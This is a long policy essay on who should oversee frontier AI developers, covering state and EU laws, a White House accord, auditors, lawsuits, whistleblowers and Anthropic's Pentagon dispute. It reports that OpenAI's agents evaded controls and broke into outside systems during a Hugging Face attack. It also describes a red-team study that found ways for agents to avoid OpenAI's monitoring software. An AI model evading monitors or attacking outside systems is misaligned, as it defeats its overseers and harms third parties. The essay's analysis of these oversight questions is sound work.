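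The biggest gap in the evidence is that it doesn't measure harm to outsiders. The Danish studies measure profits, debt, managers' departures and survival. By those measures, a developer that closed down to avoid releasing a dangerous model would be a failure, even if it had done what its overseers were there to ensure. The Novo Nordisk and Hershey cases don't fill the gap, because the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted better results, and Hershey's trustees wanted to sell at a good price and a state official stopped them. Better evidence would be how often foundation-owned drugmakers withdraw a profitable medicine before a regulator makes them, and whether they do so sooner than their competitors.

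## Checks from outside: regulators, auditors, courts and employees who speak up

A medicines regulator can order a company to withdraw a dangerous drug, whoever owns the company. It can give the same order to every rival that sells a similar drug, so none of them can take over the sales. An outside check can also carry penalties, and executives cannot remove it by rewriting their own policy.

Outsiders usually know less than an overseer inside the company, and they act later. OpenAI's staff needed about eight weeks to understand what their agents were doing around the time of the Hugging Face attack. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would have found out even later.

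### What the rules require

The three laws that matter most are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, which the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026); and the European Union's AI Act. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026.

| | Main requirements | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Timing |
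|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and register large owners | New York's attorney general, with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from January 1, 2027 |
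| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody | None | Deadlines on December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |

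SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their frameworks must describe how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The law doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only have to disclose "whether and how" they manage these risks. A company can therefore comply without doing much to manage them if its framework makes few commitments.

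Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed protections for contractors who report dangers, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. An earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

A $1 million fine is 0.005% of the $20 billion that the release in the earlier example would earn. A European fine could be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion of revenue, but even that would leave most of the profit. The Commission's power to make a company restrict or withdraw a model from the European market is a bigger threat, because the company would lose revenue from that market. Neither state law gives a regulator that power.

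SB 53 probably would not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident covers death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents did get around controls, but lawyers could dispute whether the other conditions were met. Even if the law had required a report, its 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and OpenAI made its agents' role public the day after connecting them to the attack.

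New York's 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't as easily excuse itself by saying that its staff had the facts but nobody put them together. However, New York uses nearly the same definition of an incident, and its oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The oversight office can write further reporting rules, so the law could become stricter without another vote. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

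### The White House Accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the Accord's four layers of control: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. It allows that legislators might one day write the measures into law.

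The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31. Their commitment on boards is softer. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by that date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

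David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's description is more accurate, but the Accord covers companies that had no outside overseer. An independent committee at Meta or SpaceX would be new, although Zuckerberg and Musk have enough votes to replace its members.

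### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can inspect material that a part-time director has no time to read. But under the Accord the company hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient.

Before 2002, financial auditors depended for income on the companies they audited. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a serious dispute over the accounts could have cost the firm about $52 million a year. Managers often chose the auditor in practice, and audit firms reviewed one another. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires independent directors to hire a listed company's auditor and bars the auditor from selling that client most kinds of consulting. The act also created a public board, funded by compulsory fees, to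 set standards and inspect audit firms.

| | Accounts before 2002 | Accounts after 2002 | AI safety under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Managers, in many companies | Independent directors | The company |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The company |
| Who sets auditing standards | The profession | A public board | Nobody yet, though the signatories plan to develop standards |
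| Who inspects the auditors | Other audit firms | A public board | Nobody |
| Who receives the report | Investors and the public | Investors and the public | A committee of the company's board |

The Accord copies the committee of independent directors from the 2002 reforms, but not the public board that inspects the auditors. Oddly, it also requires companies to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably check, and each company sets those standards for itself.

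Companies still pay their financial auditors, and the work is still often poor. The public board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, though they deliberately pick risky ones. Changing who pays may help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much the payment alone mattered. It also helped that inspectors could measure the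 smoke again, whereas AI auditors don't yet agree on what to measure.

Outside researchers have already found problems when developers gave them access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and learned that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs when they started testing. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models. This is better evidence for outside access than anything in the Accord, because the researchers found a specific gap and published it. But OpenAI gave them access voluntarily and could refuse next time, which a good auditing rule would prevent.

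Government testers don't depend on developers' fees. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that a presidential order in June directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office that had been doing the testing. In August the government was still keeping its evaluation rules private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that officials might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Secrecy may be sensible for tests of hacking ability, but it means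 the public can't tell whether a model passed a hard test or an easy one.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Although lawsuits usually start after the damage is done, they let outsiders demand documents that a company would never publish. A judge can also order changes that SB 53 doesn't provide for.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. These cases concern harm to particular users, which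 courts are used to handling. They could change how OpenAI designs and advertises ChatGPT, but they will have little effect on decisions about models that no customer has used.

California's suit of November 16 is closer to the problem the safety committee was meant to deal with. The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. It wants civil penalties and a court order. OpenAI has called the incident a potential "warning shot," according to Not For Private Gain. The company has also admitted that early signals should have led to a faster response, which may help the state. That could also lead other developers to publish less about their failures. The case had barely begun by early December, so no judge had decided whether a developer is responsible in this way for what its agents do.

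Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed the most ambitious case on November 12, in San Francisco. They want to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own many warnings. Basu notes, for example, that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

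This case will probably fail. Under the California law, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult if they are trying to prevent a future disaster. The companies can also argue that California's legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose to require disclosure instead of a halt. If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind five rivals at once, but not developers outside the case.

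### Employees who speak up

Regulators, auditors and courts need somebody to tell them where to look, and the best-informed people work for the developer. For years OpenAI made it expensive for them to talk after they left. Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth.

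Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that the clause should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Within about a week, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not enforce the promise. In April 2025, twelve of them, including Kokotajlo, tried to support Musk's case against the plan to end nonprofit control. Some might have kept quiet if OpenAI could still have taken their shares. One disclosure therefore removed a barrier to others, helped by the fact that the story embarrassed OpenAI and the company gave up little by dropping the clause.

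SB 53 now protects some staff from retaliation when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

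But these protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, such as those Piper's story relied on. A right to sue may not reassure employees who fear losing their jobs, like the former colleagues of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, because they would lose their jobs first and might then spend years in court.

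The law may do more good through a less prominent rule, which requires large developers to let these employees report dangers anonymously within the company and to share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses a director or officer does not have to go to that person. At Anthropic, this means staff warnings reach the directors whom the trust elected without the chief executive first deciding which ones matter. At OpenAI, the safety committee's chair is entitled to the safety information that the company's directors receive, so he should see the reports too.

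Such a channel might have mattered before July. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began breaking into outside systems. OpenAI said its leaders had not understood the early signals. These accounts could both be true if they describe different people. A quarterly report to directors is too slow to stop an attack in progress, but it could reveal that executives keep dismissing the same warning.

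### When a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its own safety policy. In principle this strengthens overseers inside the company, because executives who ignore the policy now risk a lawsuit as well as a dispute with the board. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise promising less in the policy.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is a good test because the older, stricter *Preparedness Framework* remained in force alongside it. OpenAI designates the new document as its framework under SB 53 and says it is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements." Not For Private Gain compared the two. Under the older framework, OpenAI works with third parties to run evaluations and test safeguards, while under the new one it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. The older framework makes the Safety Advisory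 Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The new one has the group assess proposed releases and make recommendations, but does not make it responsible for those decisions. The new framework also covers models used inside OpenAI only "in some cases," when they might get around oversight.

All these differences are in the direction the theory predicts. Some critics had already claimed that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid another dispute, though it also needed a document for European regulators. OpenAI (2026) says that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. That is a reasonable defence of having two documents, because a company that could face a lawsuit over every ambitious or experimental commitment might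 stop making them.

Legal requirements also made OpenAI add harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, to its new framework. In 2025, it had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked under the older one. The addition comes from the European code of practice, which the framework is also meant to satisfy, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. OpenAI admits that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory. SB 53 requires OpenAI to review the framework every year and to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, whereas it could previously have weakened its policy without announcing it.

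The older promises may still be partly enforceable. SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI publicly promised to stop developing a dangerous model and secretly carried on, the attorney general could sue over that statement, even though the promise is in the older framework. He could also argue that this framework fits the law's definition of a frontier AI framework, whatever OpenAI calls it. No court has ruled on either argument.

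So OpenAI did promise less where the law could punish it, but it kept the stronger promises where they were harder to enforce. A minimum standard would limit this effect, since no company could promise less than the standard requires. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework based on the state laws. That framework could raise the minimum for everyone. It could also replace the state laws with something weaker, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

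An inside overseer could also stop a company from narrowing its promises. OpenAI's legal department manages changes to the new framework, and the Safety and Security Committee sees important ones "for oversight." If the committee insisted on approving those changes, it could refuse any version that promised less than OpenAI's staff were already doing. The attorney general could then enforce the version the committee accepted.

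## Who should hold authority over frontier AI

If OpenAI's safety committee could reject weaker safety commitments, a handful of part-time directors would decide how much risk everyone else faces. SB 53 leaves that decision to the developers. Others have proposed giving it to independent trustees, national governments, an international body or the public. Whoever holds the authority should be competent to judge the risk and removable if they judge badly.

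### Founders and investors under ordinary law

Developers already hold most of the authority over frontier AI. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues against handing it to officials. He writes that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for political control, always on the ground that powerful technology "must be centrally managed." The alternative is to treat an AI developer like any other business, which answers in court for fraud, negligence and dangerous products but otherwise makes its own decisions.

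Founders are probably the most competent candidates, since they see the test results first and can hire almost anyone able to interpret them. They are also among the hardest to remove, at least where they hold most of the votes. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a company from causing more damage than it could pay for.

Leaving the decision to several companies creates another problem, because the most optimistic one in effect decides for everyone. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose five developers can each build the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

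Defenders of the companies can reply that the same arithmetic helps when a model is useful. A single overcautious regulator can keep a good product from everybody, while five developers give it five chances of being released. This is a good reply for a model that designs medicines, but a poor one for a model that could help start a pandemic, because people can recover more easily from a delayed medicine than from a pandemic.

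### Trustees who choose each other

When Anthropic announced the LTBT, it described the trustees as "financially disinterested." They gain nothing from a risky release, and they can outlast the founders. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the trust's special stock passing to someone not bound by the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose.

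A trustee with no financial stake can still be accountable to nobody. Suppose all the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sincerely but wrongly conclude that the safest course is for Anthropic to release every model before its rivals do. They own no shares, so nobody can accuse them of greed. The public has no vote. The trustees could decline to re-elect one another, but they have no reason to because they all agree. Those who could sue them or abolish the trust would be making money from the mistake.

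Supporters of trustees can point out that democracies often give power to people whom voters can't dismiss, such as judges and central bankers. But this comparison leaves out the role of elected officials. Ben Bernanke got his seat on the trust from the other trustees, whereas two presidents nominated him to chair the Federal Reserve, the Senate confirmed him both times, and Congress could have changed the Federal Reserve's powers while he was there.

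### National governments

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a new agency that would license the most capable AI projects and could revoke their licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. By then OpenAI had more to lose from a licensing agency, but worries about Chinese competition had also grown.

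A licensing requirement would bind every developer in the country, so none could profit from another's restraint. Voters can also remove a government, but not a founder or a trustee. Officials know less than developers about frontier models, but a government can hire experts and order companies to hand over their test results.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own part of the largest AI companies. His June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on them, payable in stock. According to his office's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the government could use its votes and "an equal representation on each company's board" to block harmful decisions. Roll Call (2026) reports that the fund holding the stock would pay dividends to taxpayers and support education, health care and housing, but that the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

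The idea of a public stake has support outside the left, but often for different reasons. President Trump has also proposed one, although the White House has not said how large it should be or how the government would use it, according to Fortune (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would put the stock into children's savings accounts. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes Altman's suggestion of a 5% stake, which would give the public some of the profit but very little control.

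Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with a large stake would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. The figures support this worry. Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, so a delay that lowered share prices by 10% would cost it $700 billion, and voters expecting a dividend would notice. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes.

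A better reply is that a government, unlike an ordinary investor, also has to care about the damage. In the earlier example, a release earns $20 billion and causes $50 billion in expected harm. A government that owned half the company would gain $10 billion, so it should still refuse the release if more than a fifth of the harm would fall on its own citizens. If nearly all the harm would fall abroad, its stake would give it a reason to approve.

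Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* agrees with Sanders that the concentration of power among technology magnates is the most urgent risk from AI, but rejects his remedy of public ownership. Public ownership would move much of that power to whoever runs the government, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 showed how a government might use it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

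American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

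Anthropic's case was partly technical. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon cared more about who decides how the military uses AI. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide such access.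 On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives," would determine the destiny of the armed forces.

The government has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. No commander would want to depend on calling Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of its limits, which a senior Pentagon official said the company had suggested in December.

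However, Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract, and the company could not have enforced them during an operation. No one disputes that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
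|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on buying sensitive defence technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, September 25 |
| Main reason | The government retaliated against criticism and gave Anthropic no chance to respond first | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude |
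| Effect | Set aside the designation under the 2010 provision | Lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work |

The California judge, Rita Lin, noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found that it had gone much further. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the same senior official wrote to Amodei about their contract, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

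In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That answers the point about deployed models, since Anthropic could still build its limits into the next one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at hostile states, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

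On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic.

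Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports the government's claim to decide what its own forces may do, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. It is much weaker evidence that a government is a good judge of AI risk. Anthropic knew more about when Claude fails, and the Pentagon wanted the limits on Claude removed because they restricted a product it was using. The government was both Anthropic's overseer and its customer, and it used its oversight power in a dispute over the terms of a purchase.

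The two roles can also conflict over safety. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in such a model might need its customer's permission to fix it. If the government had also held half the seats on Anthropic's board, it could have pushed to remove the limits from inside the company, and a court might never have examined its reasons.

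### An international body

Also in June, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight, according to Constantin. Those developers had no vote in choosing the government that gave the order. People abroad would also have no say if the US government approved a model that harmed them, and this lack of a say is the main argument for an international authority. In 2023 Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced projects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons.

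The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to kill everyone, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53, and have inspectors monitor large groups of AI chips.

An international body could recruit experts from every country, but it would have more trouble getting access to models that governments regard as military secrets. It also could not force a powerful country to comply. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty banning it from developing nuclear weapons, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

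Advocates reply that inspectors could find AI projects more easily than many weapons programmes, because frontier training needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But someone would still have to punish cheating. The international body would also be remote from the people it was meant to protect, since citizens unhappy with its decisions would have to persuade their own government to persuade the others. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI, which can assess evidence but can't order anyone to stop.

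### Asking the public

OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that "no single individual, company, or even country" should dictate how AI behaves. One way to act on this is to hold a citizens' assembly, where ordinary people chosen by lot question experts and recommend a policy. Its members have no shares in AI developers to protect and don't need to win an election.

One objection to giving citizens' assemblies authority over frontier AI is that their members don't know enough to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Supporters answer that juries decide complicated cases after hearing experts, and that how much risk to accept is not a purely technical question. Another problem is that an assembly breaks up when it has finished, so nobody can remove its members for a bad recommendation. Whoever called the assembly can also ignore its advice, even when it is good. Ireland's assembly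 of 99 citizens mattered because the government put its recommendation to legalise abortion to a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters agreed.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to design and test ways of collecting public views. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya et al., 2023) describes one such process, used to write rules for how AI assistants should discuss medical advice, vaccines and wars. Participants discussed each topic online, software identified points on which different groups agreed, and GPT-4 turned these into draft rules. Experts and the public then revised the drafts before a final vote. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. Between 75% and 81% of Americans who evaluated the rules supported them, with at least 70% support in every age, sex, religion,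 race, education and party group.

Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to let the public write a constitution for a model, meaning a list of principles the model uses to judge its own answers during training. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, contributed 1,127 statements on an online platform and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Anthropic kept principles with broad support and left out those that divided people, then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own.

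The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories than the one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as good at language and mathematics. So ordinary people could write usable principles without making the model worse, although this was a small research model that Anthropic did not sell.

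The results had a limited effect on the companies' products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the experiment, on respecting disability rights. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution that its own staff had written. OpenAI formed a team to continue the work after its grants ended. In 2025 that team asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how models should behave, and OpenAI changed some of its published rules in response.

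In their public consultation experiments, OpenAI and Anthropic chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. They asked how a model should talk to people, not whether to train a more dangerous one or when to release it. The experiments are good evidence that companies can consult the public cheaply, but they hardly test whether the public could constrain a developer.

### Mixing the answers

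Each of these bodies has a different weakness, so several proposals divide authority among them. Sanders's bill combines public ownership with appointed overseers. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, an Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares to block harmful decisions. The president would appoint the fund's seven board members, subject to confirmation. The bill had no official cosponsors in June, but Fortune (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders argued for something similar at a presentation by Pope Leo XIV.

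The bill may give the government less power to block decisions than it appears to. If the government held seven of 14 board seats, its directors could defeat any proposal that needed the board's approval by forcing a tie. But if the chief executive could release a model without asking the board, seven votes would not be enough to order a halt. The commission would need a rule requiring every dangerous release to go to the board first.

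A government can also have a veto without much of a stake. In June 2025 the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president block plant closures and other major changes. Within about three months, the administration used it to stop the company from ending steel processing at a mill in Illinois. This kind of veto can work quickly, but officials used it to protect local jobs, which was also the aim of Pennsylvania's attorney general at Hershey. Officials could use a golden share in an AI developer to block a dangerous release, but also to keep a data centre open in a marginal state.

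Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market in regulation. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators could compete to find better methods and pay enough to attract experts, while the government could revoke the licence of any that did badly. Officials would need to know less about the models, and voters could still remove the officials.

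Regulators that compete for developers' business might also compete to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results, which works well for frequent harms but badly for rare disasters. Suppose a good regulator allows a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and a bad one allows 1%. The good regulator has about a 99% chance of avoiding one for ten years, and the bad one has about a 90% chance. Their records would probably look identical, so the government would have to inspect their methods, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

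The proposal still has supporters. In 2025 the nonprofit Fathom backed a Californian bill, SB 813, that would have let developers seek certification from licensed private bodies in return for some protection from lawsuits. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, published a similar plan that year. SB 813 did not become law in 2025. The protection from lawsuits was its most doubtful part, because it would have weakened an existing check before anyone knew whether the private regulators were effective.

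Publicly appointed trustees would be a smaller change. Someone outside Anthropic could choose some of the LTBT's members, who would still own no shares, and the trustees would no longer choose all their own successors. Sanders's commission applies the same principle to a public fund. But if the president had made all the appointments, Trump could have filled the trust with people who shared Hegseth's view of Anthropic's limits. Dividing the appointments among several bodies would make that harder. The Carlsberg Foundation has a scientific academy choose its board, which has the added advantage that the academy knows who the experts are.
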